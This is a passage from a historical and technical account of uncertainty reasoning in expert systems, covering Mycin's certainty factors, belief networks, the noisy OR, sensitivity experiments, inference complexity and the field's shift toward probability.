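The user also tells the program whether the project needs both tasks to succeed or only one. If the second task has a 0.5 chance of success and is independent of the first, the project's chance of technical success is 0.24 when it needs both tasks and 0.74 when it needs only one.

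## What uncertainty remains in the rules that build the model?

RACHEL, Holtzman's program for infertile couples, had no certainty factors on its rules, but the rules could still be wrong. They determined what went into a couple's influence diagram, and solving the diagram does not reveal a mistake in that choice.

### What the model leaves out

For the invented couple, surgery had an expected utility of 30 and drug treatment 20. If the operation also carries a 15% chance of a complication that the couple would count as a loss of 80, the expected utility of surgery falls by 12, to 18, and the program should recommend the drugs. But if no rule adds a node for the complication, the program still recommends surgery, 30 to 20. The arithmetic is correct for the diagram, and a user could not tell from the result that a node is missing.

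A program can also leave out an option. If waiting another year had no drawbacks for the couple and gave them a 32% chance of a child, it would be better than both treatments. Holtzman and Breese put finding new options first among the kinds of help people need with hard decisions, but their paper discusses only the other kinds. Wellman and Heckerman say that waiting is technically difficult to include in a decision model, and that easy steps, such as asking the patient another question, are usually left out.

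Certainty factors would not have helped here. In Mycin they represented doubt about rules that someone had written, and a missing rule left no trace in either Mycin or RACHEL. It is also unclear what a certainty factor on one of RACHEL's rules would do. A node is either in the diagram or not, so a rule that added one with certainty 0.6 would need a cut-off, like Mycin's 0.2, to determine whether the node was included.

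A more useful test is whether the node changes the recommendation, which is why Holtzman and Breese wanted sensitivity analysis during model-building. Suppose the doctor thinks the chance of the complication is between 5% and 20%. Over that range, the expected utility of surgery falls from 26 to 14, and the recommendation changes when the chance reaches 12.5%, so the program has to keep the node and the estimate is worth refining. If the couple would count the complication as a loss of only 20, the expected utility of surgery never falls below 26 and the program can drop the node.

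But someone has to propose a complication before anyone can test it. Testing variables one at a time can also mislead. Two complications that each lower the value of surgery from 30 to 24 look harmless separately, but together they lower it to 18.

The couple can also change the model and solve it again. They will probably notice if it ignores something they care about, such as time away from work, but they are much less likely to notice a missing surgical complication, because they came to the program for medical knowledge. Holtzman and Breese worried less about omissions than about clutter, which is reasonable when a client and an analyst are talking, but a program lists only the issues its rules produce.

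Another possibility is to build two diagrams and compare them. If both recommend surgery, the difference between them doesn't matter. If they disagree, the doctor can express the doubt about structure as a probability for each diagram. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the complication applies to this kind of operation. Surgery is worth 30 in one diagram and 18 in the other, or 24 on average, so it still beats the drugs. This works for a few rival diagrams, but ten optional nodes allow 1,024 of them, and the doctor can't give a probability to a diagram that nobody has thought of.

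Wellman and Heckerman reviewed the methods available in the 1980s for deciding with an incomplete model. A program can fill in missing probabilities by maximum entropy, choose the option with the least bad worst case, or request more estimates. They point out that these methods all address missing numbers but not missing options or events. They saw promise in programs that generate options. ONYX, a treatment planner by Curtis Langlotz and colleagues, combined general treatment knowledge with a patient's data to produce a manageable set of plans, then compared them by decision analysis. Nobody has to list every plan in advance for such a program, but someone still has to describe the drugs and tests that make up the plans.

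Experiments can partly answer how much harm an omission does. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) tested this in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, using networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. When some simulated patients had diseases that were not in the network, diagnosis got only modestly worse. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but a missing option or cost could still reverse a recommendation even if the network included every disease.

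### How precise the numbers have to be

Belief networks also need more numbers than rules do. Mr Holmes's case took five certainty factors when written as rules and twelve probabilities when written as a network. If each probability had to be accurate, the extra numbers would be a serious burden, and people often made this complaint about belief networks.

The 1996 experiments were mainly meant to find out how accurate the probabilities had to be. A companion paper from the same year, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013), describes one of them in detail. The researchers started from an existing medical knowledge base, CPCS, which contained ratings on a five-point scale of how often each disease causes each finding. They converted the ratings into probabilities and extracted three networks covering two,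 three and four diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes respectively.

Besides the priors of the diseases, the networks contained two kinds of probability. A link probability is the chance that a disease produces a finding, and a leak probability is the chance that a finding appears without any of the causes in the network. The researchers added random errors to one kind at a time. They added them to the logarithm of the odds, so that no probability could go above 1 or below 0, and used three sizes of error. For a probability of 0.8, an error of one standard deviation has these effects:

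| Standard deviation (powers of ten in the odds) | Error downwards | Error upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.9998 |

Even the smallest of these errors is large. An expert who meant 0.8 but wrote 0.29 would have described a common symptom as uncommon.

The experiment used ten noisy versions of each network for every kind of probability and every size of error, plus the three originals, for a total of 273 networks. The test patients were simulated from the full knowledge base, and their findings arrived in five stages, from what a patient would volunteer to the results of a biopsy. The score was the average probability that a network assigned to the true state of each disease, present or absent. The experiment took 291,200 runs.

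Without noise, the networks scored an average of 0.978 once all the findings were in. Scores fell as noise increased, but Henrion and colleagues call the loss surprisingly small for errors of this size. Errors in the links lowered scores the most overall. With noisy leaks and priors, scores fell little until the largest errors, when they dropped sharply.

Errors in the links made the networks miss diseases because such errors weaken the evidence on average. Suppose a finding has a leak of 0.01 and a link of 0.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 50. An error that raises the link to 0.9 raises the ratio to 90, which is less than double. An equal error that lowers the link to 0.1 reduces the ratio to 11, less than a quarter of what it was. Errors in the leaks tend to strengthen the evidence, so they produced false alarms instead.

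One reason for the robustness is that enough evidence pushes a probability close to 0 or 1, where errors have little effect. Dividing the odds by 3 lowers a probability of 0.75 to 0.5, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.97.

The other reason is less reassuring because it comes from the scoring. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. A program that always answers 0.7 gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. A program that randomly answers 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half gets the same score, because its average answer is also 0.7. (Henrion and colleagues print 0.56 because they add 0.49 and 0.09 incorrectly.) Henrion and colleagues argue that we shouldn't care about errors that cancel out in this way, and that if imprecision leaves the diagnosis as good as before, it should leave the decisions as good too.

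Their own example counts against the second claim. Suppose the disease costs a patient 100 if untreated and the treatment costs 50, so the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 0.5. Under the first program, every patient is treated, at a cost of 50 each. Under the second, half the patients go untreated, at an expected cost of 70 each, which raises the average to 60. The second program therefore leads to worse treatment, even though the two have the same score. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy network can score higher by disagreeing with the original.

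Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, raised a different objection. Large noise of this kind pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1 instead of scattering them around their original values. They argue that differences in sensitivity may be valid only for errors too small to do this. All three noise levels in the 1996 experiment were above that limit. This casts doubt on the finding that links matter more than leaks and priors, but less on the main result, since a network that tolerates extreme errors will probably tolerate ordinary ones.

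The errors were also random, whereas an expert might overstate every link. If ten independent findings each have a likelihood ratio twice as large as it should be, the odds end up 1,024 times too high. Pradhan and colleagues partly tested this in another experiment by changing how the five-point scale was converted into probabilities, which shifted many numbers at once. Even extreme changes led to only modest losses. Henrion and colleagues still warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis.

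These results support belief networks, but they also weaken the case against certainty factors. If a network can diagnose liver disease with badly distorted probabilities, it is no great criticism of Mycin that its experts chose their numbers roughly. Clancey and Cooper had found a similar tolerance when they rounded Mycin's certainty factors. The complaint about how the numbers combine remains. Henrion and colleagues add that in a network one can tell an error in a number from an error in an independence assumption, which is hard in a system like Mycin.

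They also conclude that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships matters much more than measuring the relationships precisely. In a decision system, the rules that build the model determine which of these it includes, so a mistake in a rule may matter more than a poor estimate in one of the tables.

### The same formula, from cause to effect

The 1996 networks relied on the noisy OR, as most large diagnostic networks did at the time. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) describes such shortcuts as a response to the impossible task of filling in full probability tables. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, covered about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, with 40,000 links between them, or an average of ten diseases per finding. Full tables would need at least 4 million probabilities. The noisy OR needs about 44,600, with one for each link, one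 leak probability for each finding and one prior for each disease. This is slightly more than one number per link, close to Mycin's one number per rule.

The noisy OR also uses Mycin's arithmetic. If two independent causes produce an effect with probabilities *x* and *y*, together they produce it with probability *x* + *y* − *xy*, as in FRAIL3. Parallel combination uses the same formula for two positive certainty factors. In *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, Lucas (2001) calls the noisy OR an apparent reinvention of a function from the certainty-factor model. Lucas thinks critics who regarded the model as a historical curiosity underestimated its principles, since similar structures occur frequently in practical networks.

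Lecture slides based on Lucas's paper, *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, give an example with one rule that flu causes fever (certainty factor 0.8) and another that a common cold does (0.3). The patient certainly has a cold and has flu with a certainty factor of 0.6. Serial combination gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for fever from flu, and combining this in parallel with the 0.3 from the cold gives 0.636. A belief network that uses the same numbers as probabilities also gives 0.636.

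The match depends on several assumptions. Each cause must act without helping or blocking the other. There must be no fever when neither illness is present, which means a leak of 0. The serial step also needs this assumption, because Mycin passed on nothing when a rule's evidence was false. The 0.6 must also be a probability, although certainty factors were supposed to measure changes in belief.

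Lucas makes the same claim for the noisy AND, in which an effect requires every cause. The noisy AND multiplies probabilities, whereas Mycin took the smallest number when a rule joined its conditions with "and". For conditions at 0.8 and 0.6, the noisy AND gives 0.48 and Mycin gives 0.6. Mycin does multiply when it combines two rules that both count against a conclusion. It adds 1 to each rule's CF, multiplies the two sums, and subtracts 1 to get the combined CF.

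Most of Mycin's own rules ran from findings to organisms, and for those the resemblance is only in the formula. A round shape and growth in chains don't cause an organism to be a streptococcus. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that combining such findings requires them to be conditionally independent given the hypothesis, which is an assumption about evidence, not causes. But some medical rules run from cause to effect. In the earlier example, separate rules for a burn, a surgical wound and a catheter gave 0.88 for a patient with all three. That figure is correct if each is a separate route with a 50% chance of letting the organism in.

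In a network, the same numbers also support reasoning in the other direction, from a symptom to its causes. Suppose that 10% of patients have flu and 20% have a cold, independently, and that the links to fever are again 0.8 and 0.3. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu is 0.60. If the doctor then learns that the patient has a cold, the probability of flu falls to 0.24, because the cold may explain the fever. As with Holmes's alarm, separate rules can't produce this result, whichever way they run.

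Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, measured the difference on real patients in 1993. They took 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*, in which pathologists had established the true diagnosis at autopsy. Many of the patients had several diseases. They diagnosed each case with three models that all started from the same QMR probabilities. One of the models was mathematically equivalent to Mycin's parallel combination. In the first case, the patient had 51 positive findings and four diseases:

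| Model | How it treats the diseases | Diseases with a probability above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | the patient has exactly one | none |
| Parallel combination | each is judged separately | 43 of the 50 leading candidates |
| Noisy OR | several can share in explaining a finding | 5 |

Parallel combination gave every disease full credit for every finding it could explain, even when another disease had already explained it. Across the 20 cases, the noisy OR agreed best with the autopsies, although simple Bayes came closer in some cases with a single disease. In three cases, the noisy OR ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. The three models used the same underlying probabilities and differed only in their assumptions, so their different results are good evidence that the assumptions can matter a great deal.

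### The cost of solving

In Heckerman and Shwe's test, parallel combination took less than a second per case and the noisy OR took up to three hours. They knew of no practical way to compute exact answers for these patients. An exact method, Quickscore, was efficient for up to about 15 positive findings, but their patients had 18 to 51.

Gregory Cooper, who had helped to round Mycin's certainty factors, proved in 1990 that this difficulty is general. He showed that solving belief networks exactly is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve a huge family of puzzles for which computer scientists have never found a fast method. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network.

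Suppose a puzzle has three statements, A, B and C, and three requirements: A or B is true, A is false or C is true, and B and C are not both true. The network has a node for each statement, which is true with a probability of 0.5. Each requirement also gets a node, which is true exactly when the statements meet it, and a last node is true when all the requirements are met. Two of the eight combinations of A, B and C meet every requirement, so the last node has a probability of 2/8, or 0.25. If the puzzle had no solution, the probability would be 0, so calculating it shows whether a solution exists. A person can check eight combinations by hand, but a puzzle with a hundred statements has about 10³⁰ combinations.

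This result concerns the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) notes that some classes of network are much easier. Holmes's network is one of them, because only one path connects any two of its nodes. Medical networks usually have many paths, since diseases share findings.

The noise experiments suggest that an approximate answer would often be good enough. One approach is to simulate many patients from the network's probabilities and count how many of those with the observed findings have the disease. Few simulated patients will match 51 findings by chance, so practical methods fix the findings in advance and weight each simulated patient by how probable those findings are for that patient. Heckerman and Shwe used a method of this kind, with 70,000 to 100,000 samples per case.

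Sampling has no general guarantee, however. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating the answer within a fixed margin is NP-hard. In 1997 they found a sampling method that is guaranteed to be fast if the probabilities are not too extreme. According to Huggins, the test is to divide the highest probability of each value of a variable, over all states of its causes, by the lowest. In the logic puzzle some of these ratios are infinite, because a requirement is either certainly met or certainly not. For Holmes's newscast, the ratio is 0.9/0.0002, or 4,500, which is also its likelihood ratio. The strong evidence that helps diagnosis therefore also weakens the guarantee.

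Decision systems face the same computational demands. Cooper (2022), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, showed that both exact and approximate methods for belief networks can also solve influence diagrams. A smaller model takes less time to solve. Henrion and colleagues used one in the noise experiments because the full CPCS network had 365 nodes and was impractical to solve. RACHEL also saves time by building a diagram for one couple, but any node that the rules leave out to save time could have changed the recommendation.

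## Why did certainty factors spread, and why did researchers turn to probability?

The Mycin group knew most of the objections to certainty factors by early 1976, before Adams published them. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the alternatives in Shortliffe's January 1976 memo resembled the scheme SRI was developing for PROSPECTOR at about the same time. The group could have moved towards probability then, years before most AI researchers did. It kept certainty factors instead, and others soon began building programs with them.

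### The emails of 1976

In emails about Victor Yu's meningitis rules, some members of the group showed how little they trusted the model. Buchanan, who had devised it with Shortliffe, wrote that "we all know" it needed improving. A visiting student from France had begun the work but was not going to finish it. Buchanan didn't doubt that Yu's rules worked, but worried that Yu would come to depend on a combining function that the group hoped to replace soon.

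According to Carli Scott, Yu adjusted the numbers on various rules until they suited Mycin's function and the 0.2 threshold, which produced a scale with steps of 0.05. Yu then placed each new rule on the scale and left it there. If the program gave a wrong answer, Yu looked for missing medical information instead of changing a number. The numbers therefore had a fairly definite meaning, but only for someone using Mycin's function.

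Jan Aikins thought certainty factors gave doctors a common-sense idea of how valid a rule was, and that the group shouldn't define them too carefully. Aikins argued that more exact definitions would invite doctors elsewhere to disagree and take time away from adding medical knowledge. Yu replied that disagreement was an advantage. The program dealt with human lives, so the group ought to know if a doctor on the East Coast had data against one of the numbers. On the question of time, Yu referred Aikins to the verses in the Gospel of Matthew about a house built on rock and a house built on sand.

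"Major Lessons from This Work," the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 collection, traces the dispute to two ways of writing rules. Some rule writers chose each rule's number independently and trusted that about as many numbers would be too high as too low. Others compared each new rule with existing ones and gave it about 0.8 if its evidence was about as strong as that in a 0.8 rule.

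The group never settled the argument and had little reason to, because Mycin was already giving good advice, time was short, and the 1979 rounding experiment suggested that four or five degrees of strength were enough. These were sensible reasons to leave Mycin unchanged, but weaker reasons to use the same method in other programs, which would have different rules and might depend more on the exact numbers.

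### Before Mycin

Medical programs had used probability for more than a decade by then. Heckerman writes that Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed it in 1959, Homer Warner built a program to diagnose heart disease in 1961, and many others had followed by 1970. These programs made the "idiot Bayes" assumptions, and several were more accurate than experienced physicians.

Critics in the early 1970s objected that these programs covered only small areas of medicine. One group of researchers found that accuracy fell significantly as they added findings, and traced the fall to findings that were not independent. Researchers saw only two options: falsely assume that findings were independent, or specify a probability for every combination of findings. Certainty factors seemed to let them avoid both.

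The criticism was partly unfair. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) cites a simple Bayesian program from Leeds that helped doctors diagnose abdominal pain from 55 findings. In a trial at 12 hospitals, the program halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery. Mycin's builders had meant to test their program on hospital wards but never did. However, the Leeds trial was not published until 1986, and it concerned one fairly narrow problem.

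In the memoir *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalls that when he arrived at Stanford in the early 1980s, after six years of physics, he was told "very clearly" that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty and that certainty factors were better. He adds that AI researchers had overlooked a third option, graphs of the kind now called belief networks. The geneticist Sewall Wright had described such graphs in 1921, and they let a system builder assume independence only where it seemed true.

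### A shell for building expert systems

Certainty factors reached other fields through EMYCIN, the version of Mycin without its medical knowledge. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, van Melle began in the autumn of 1974 by testing whether the program could diagnose something other than infections. He wrote fifteen rules for the horn circuit in a 1975 Pontiac service manual. None of them had to express uncertainty. The test succeeded, and Joshua Lederberg suggested the name "Essential Mycin".

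EMYCIN was designed for people who wanted to build a consultation program. It asked them for the objects, attributes and rules of their subject, accepted rules in a shorthand, and supplied the questioning, the explanations and the arithmetic. Two programs that Bennett and Engelmore describe in *Experience Using EMYCIN* made very different use of the arithmetic:

| | SACON | CLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | how to analyse stresses in structures such as aircraft wings | bleeding disorders |
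| Rules | 170 | about 60 |
| Expert's work | about two months | about three days |
| Certainty factors | none | for suggestive clinical evidence |

SACON advised engineers using a large simulation program that took about a year to learn. It estimated the worst stresses a structure would face and chose a method of analysis to suit them. Because the estimates were deliberately cautious, its rules could draw definite conclusions. For example, if a metal part would bear a stress above a set level for thousands of cycles, fatigue was certainly among the things to analyse.

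CLOT was a prototype built with a third-year medical student to explore ways of drawing out an expert's knowledge at the start of a project. No recognised specialist had refined its rules, yet in a sample consultation it reported a coagulation defect with a certainty factor of 0.97. EMYCIN made such a number easy to produce, and a user could not tell from it how little work had gone into the rules.

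SACON and the car horn example also suggest that people wanted the shell more than the certainty factors that came with it. The shell could ask questions, explain itself and take new rules easily. EMYCIN checked whether one rule's conditions repeated another's, but it couldn't detect when two differently worded findings had the same cause. The people writing the rules still had to notice that.

The method also spread to IRIS, a program for diagnosing glaucoma at Rutgers University, and to PUFF, an EMYCIN program that interpreted lung tests. The University of Texas at Austin's course notes on EMYCIN call EMYCIN the first widely used expert system tool and mention several derivative versions. According to Wyatt, much of the reason universities and companies experimented with expert systems in the early 1980s was that EMYCIN was widely available. Mycin itself played almost no part in this spread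 as a working medical program, because the group stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978.

### PROSPECTOR's two numbers

PROSPECTOR's designers, including Richard Duda and Peter Hart, faced the same problem in geology and chose likelihood ratios. Each rule had two, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent, and each hypothesis had a prior probability. Suppose finding a mineral multiplies the odds of an ore deposit by 20, and looking for it without finding it multiplies them by 0.5. A prior of 1% then rises to 17% or falls to 0.5%. Mycin would need separate rules for finding the mineral and for failing to find it, each with a single certainty factor.

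Shortliffe's memo had favoured a similar scheme, and students could soon try both approaches. Mellish's teaching file *Expert Systems* (1983) includes one programming library modelled on EMYCIN and another modelled on PROSPECTOR.

PROSPECTOR used likelihood ratios but was not fully probabilistic. In the foreword to Heckerman's 1991 book, Shortliffe writes that the program departed far enough from classical probability to count as another ad hoc method. It still combined evidence rule by rule, so it was no better than Mycin at detecting when two findings came from the same source.

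In his memoir, Heckerman traces belief networks back to PROSPECTOR. He writes that Ron Howard and Jim Matheson saw the program's network of rules at the Stanford Research Institute, where Hart had gone to work, and that it inspired them to create influence diagrams. Judea Pearl then heard Howard talk about influence diagrams and began to work on belief networks. The first link is doubtful because Bielza and colleagues date influence diagrams to 1973, before PROSPECTOR, so the program can at most have affected how Howard and Matheson developed them. The memoir also calls PROSPECTOR's method a variant of certainty factors and dates it to 1978, although Duda and colleagues had published it in 1976.

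### Los Angeles, 1985

Pearl and the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman started an open dispute about probability at the main American AI conference in 1984. Cheeseman's 1985 paper *In Defense of Probability* argued that AI did not need its various new schemes for uncertainty, because probability was enough if used correctly. Cheeseman thought many objections to probability came from treating it as a long-run frequency. If it is a degree of belief, a program can use it where no one has collected statistics. This answered the complaint about missing data, but the number of probabilities a program needed from its expert still had to be manageable.

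That summer, researchers met in Los Angeles for the first workshop on uncertainty in AI. The rankdblp bibliography lists papers from several schools of thought. Cheeseman compared probability with fuzzy reasoning, Spiegelhalter wrote on probability in expert systems, and Glenn Shafer, after whom Dempster–Shafer theory is partly named, wrote on probability judgement.

Two of the papers came from Shortliffe's own group and criticised Mycin. Heckerman was his doctoral student and, early that year, a teaching assistant on one of his courses. While listening to Shortliffe explain certainty factors, Heckerman wondered whether they were likelihood ratios in disguise. That night he tried rescaling the likelihood ratio λ as (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), and found that the result met the 1975 criteria and came close to Mycin's functions. He was nervous about showing this to Shortliffe, but Shortliffe was "very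 gracious", took an interest, and gave him papers to help him prepare a publication.

The result gave certainty factors a meaning in probability theory, which could have served as a defence of them. But Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) stresses that this meaning requires conditions that rarely hold in practice. The independence assumptions have to hold, and the rules have to form a tree, in which no piece of evidence reaches a conclusion by two routes. The news reports that all came from one telephone interview break the second condition.

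In the other paper, *The Inconsistent Use of Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985), Horvitz and Heckerman argued that two influential expert systems, Mycin and INTERNIST-1, conflated a change in belief with a degree of belief.

Heckerman remembers a surprisingly good reception, at least from supporters of probability. Ross Shachter and Jack Breese were perhaps the most surprised that such a result came from Stanford, where certainty factors originated. Breese had been working on decision systems in another Stanford department, but he and Heckerman first met in Los Angeles. Decision analysts and AI researchers on the same campus had been working on the same problem with little contact.

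The workshop did not settle the matter. Heckerman went on to argue that only a rescaled likelihood ratio could meet the criteria for a measure of change, but he recalls that critics of probability were still in the majority. Their main remaining objection was that nobody had built a successful expert system with probabilities. The Leeds program was a counterexample if small fields counted, but the objection was fair for large ones.

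### What changed Shortliffe's mind

Shortliffe had already given up the theoretical case for certainty factors. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the attempt to justify them by probability theory "flawed" and describes them as a set of heuristics for combining uncertainty with costs and benefits. It suggests reading a certainty factor as a measure of how important it is to act on a conclusion. That would explain the large number for *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, but the number would no longer measure how probable the infection is.

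The group also admitted in the chapter that it had broken the independence assumption on purpose. Doctors often lack some test results, so the group wrote overlapping rules that could reach the same conclusion from different findings. For example, a fever and a high white cell count both point to a severe infection, so the program could use one if the other was missing. If both were present, however, it could count much the same evidence twice. The group tried to compensate by putting related findings in one rule or lowering the numbers on overlapping rules.

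In 1984 the group still defended certainty factors on practical grounds, saying that experts couldn't or wouldn't supply the separate probabilities and utilities that a decision-theoretic program would need. It also saw promise in Dempster–Shafer theory rather than ordinary probability.

Pathfinder weakened the practical case for avoiding probability. In his foreword, Shortliffe lists four reasons builders of medical programs had abandoned probability in the early 1970s: the false independence assumptions, the number of probabilities to collect, the difficulty of revising them, and the computing time. He writes that he had expected these concerns to stand until someone validated a substantial probabilistic system.

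The number of probabilities was a serious obstacle for Pathfinder, which by then covered more than 60 diseases and about 100 features. Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani first tried to draw the whole belief network directly, and failed. Nathwani found it hard to think about how a feature related to all the diseases at once but easy to compare two similar diseases. Heckerman wrote a program in which the expert draws a small network for each pair of similar diseases. For sore throats, one small network might contain only the findings that distinguish a streptococcal infection from a viral one. The program then merges the small networks into one. With this method, Nathwani built the network for the whole field in about 40 hours.

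A second tool reduced the number of probabilities. For each finding, the expert groups the diseases that the finding doesn't help to tell apart. If spots on the palate divide five causes of sore throat into two groups, the expert estimates the chance of spots twice instead of five times. In Pathfinder, this cut the total from 75,000 probabilities to 14,000. That was still far more than Mycin's 500 or so rules, and Nathwani spent four months building and testing the new model. Both tools also relied on each patient having only one of the diseases, which is reasonable for a piece of lymph node but not for most of medicine.

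Computing time had also become less of an obstacle. Wyatt singles out an algorithm that Steffen Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988. It computes exact probabilities even when several paths connect the variables, by grouping the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree and passing results between the clusters. The algorithm is fast only if the clusters stay small, which they do in many useful networks.

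In July 1991, in the foreword to a book by his student Heckerman, Shortliffe wrote that Heckerman's work "has convinced me" that formal probability could be practical in expert systems. He named the objections he had held for years and accepted that there were now ways to meet them, so this was more than the generosity expected in such a foreword. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which the two published the following year, describes certainty factors as still a common method and sets out their theoretical and practical limitations. It recommends belief networks as a promising way to build expert systems that overcomes many of these limitations. The change from 1984 was mainly in whether probability seemed practical, since certainty factors had already lost their theoretical justification by then.

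By then probability had commercial uses too. Nathwani, Horvitz and Heckerman had founded Intellipath to sell diagnostic programs for pathologists. In 1986 Horvitz, Heckerman and Breese started Knowledge Industries, for diagnosis in any field. Engineers used Heckerman's methods for jet engines and gas turbines. Microsoft later took over Knowledge Industries to hire its three founders. Heckerman credits these working systems, and those of many other researchers, with winning AI researchers over to probability.

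Some users were also giving up on large sets of rules, regardless of how the rules represented uncertainty. Wyatt reports that disillusionment grew as companies and hospitals found such sets hard to maintain, because the effect of each rule depended on the others. In 1999 he thought it would be "a serious mistake" to build a medical program with Mycin's techniques, though he doubted that the later methods would have matured as they did without Mycin.

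### Certainty factors in 2026

Medical researchers still cite Mycin, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its certainty factors. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), which uses a language model to write clinical decision rules, names Mycin as an early example of explicit rules and reasoning that a doctor can trace. The paper's historical account doesn't mention certainty factors.

Mycin's combining function itself remains in use among researchers who study automated reasoning. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, include van Melle's revision among the ways to merge two numerical judgements of the same yes-or-no question. The judgements might come from two language models, or from a model that writes an answer and another that criticises it. Tammet and colleagues argue that the right formula depends on what the numbers mean. For the numbers 0.8 and 0.3, some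 of the possibilities are:

| Meaning of 0.8 and 0.3 | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities in two equally likely cases, only one of which is real | average | 0.55 |
| probabilities from independent evidence, with a prior of 0.5 | multiply the odds | 0.63 |
| strength of evidence for a claim and against it | Mycin's revised function | 0.71 |
| chances of two independent events, either of which is enough | *x* + *y* − *xy* | 0.86 |

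All four results are above 0.5, so a program that only has to answer yes or no gives the same answer with any of them. If acting on a wrong yes would be harmful and the program therefore needs a probability of at least 0.75 to act, only the last formula gives a high enough result. Differences between certainty factors had similarly been hidden in Mycin because they didn't change its prescriptions.

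Tammet and colleagues also give the revised function a new interpretation. Suppose that items of supporting evidence turn up at random, at an average rate that gives a 0.8 chance of at least one. That rate is −ln(1 − 0.8), or 1.61. Contrary evidence of strength 0.3 has a rate of −ln(1 − 0.3), or 0.36, and refutes supporting items at that rate. Supporting items then survive at a rate of 1.25, and the chance that at least one survives is

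$$1 - e^{-1.25} = 0.71$$

When evidence really behaves like this, the result answers the old complaint that nobody could say what the combined number meant. It doesn't justify using the function elsewhere, and Tammet and colleagues repeat Heckerman's warning about independence. They add that studies of language models usually choose a formula by its benchmark score and don't model how the judgements depend on one another.

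Tammet's own program, GK, attaches confidence values to facts and rules, somewhat as Mycin did. When two lines of reasoning support the same conclusion and share no uncertain premises, GK combines them with Mycin's formula for supporting evidence. Tammet (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, explains that the program also records which premises each line uses, so that it can count a shared one only once. If the lines have strengths *x* and *y*, and the premises they share have a combined strength *s*, the result is

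$$x + y - \frac{xy}{s}$$

Suppose two news reports rest on the same interview. Confidence in the interview is 0.7, and confidence that each report repeats it accurately is 0.9. Each line of reasoning then has a strength of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Mycin's function would combine the two into 0.86, but GK gives 0.69, just below the confidence in the interview.

GK also settles conflicts about a premise before using it. If the evidence that an animal is a bird is 0.5 for and 0.5 against, an earlier version could still conclude that it flies, with a strength of 0.45. The new version draws no conclusion. Mycin wouldn't have drawn one either, because it collected all the evidence on a premise before using it, and here the two sides cancel out.

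Other old difficulties remain. If an author enters the same uncertain statement twice, GK treats it as two independent sources, so authors still have to check their rules for repetition. Tammet also states explicitly that GK's results measure support for a conclusion, not the probability that it is true. Mr Holmes's rules would still go wrong in GK, because the news of an earthquake would add another line of reasoning from the alarm to a burglar.
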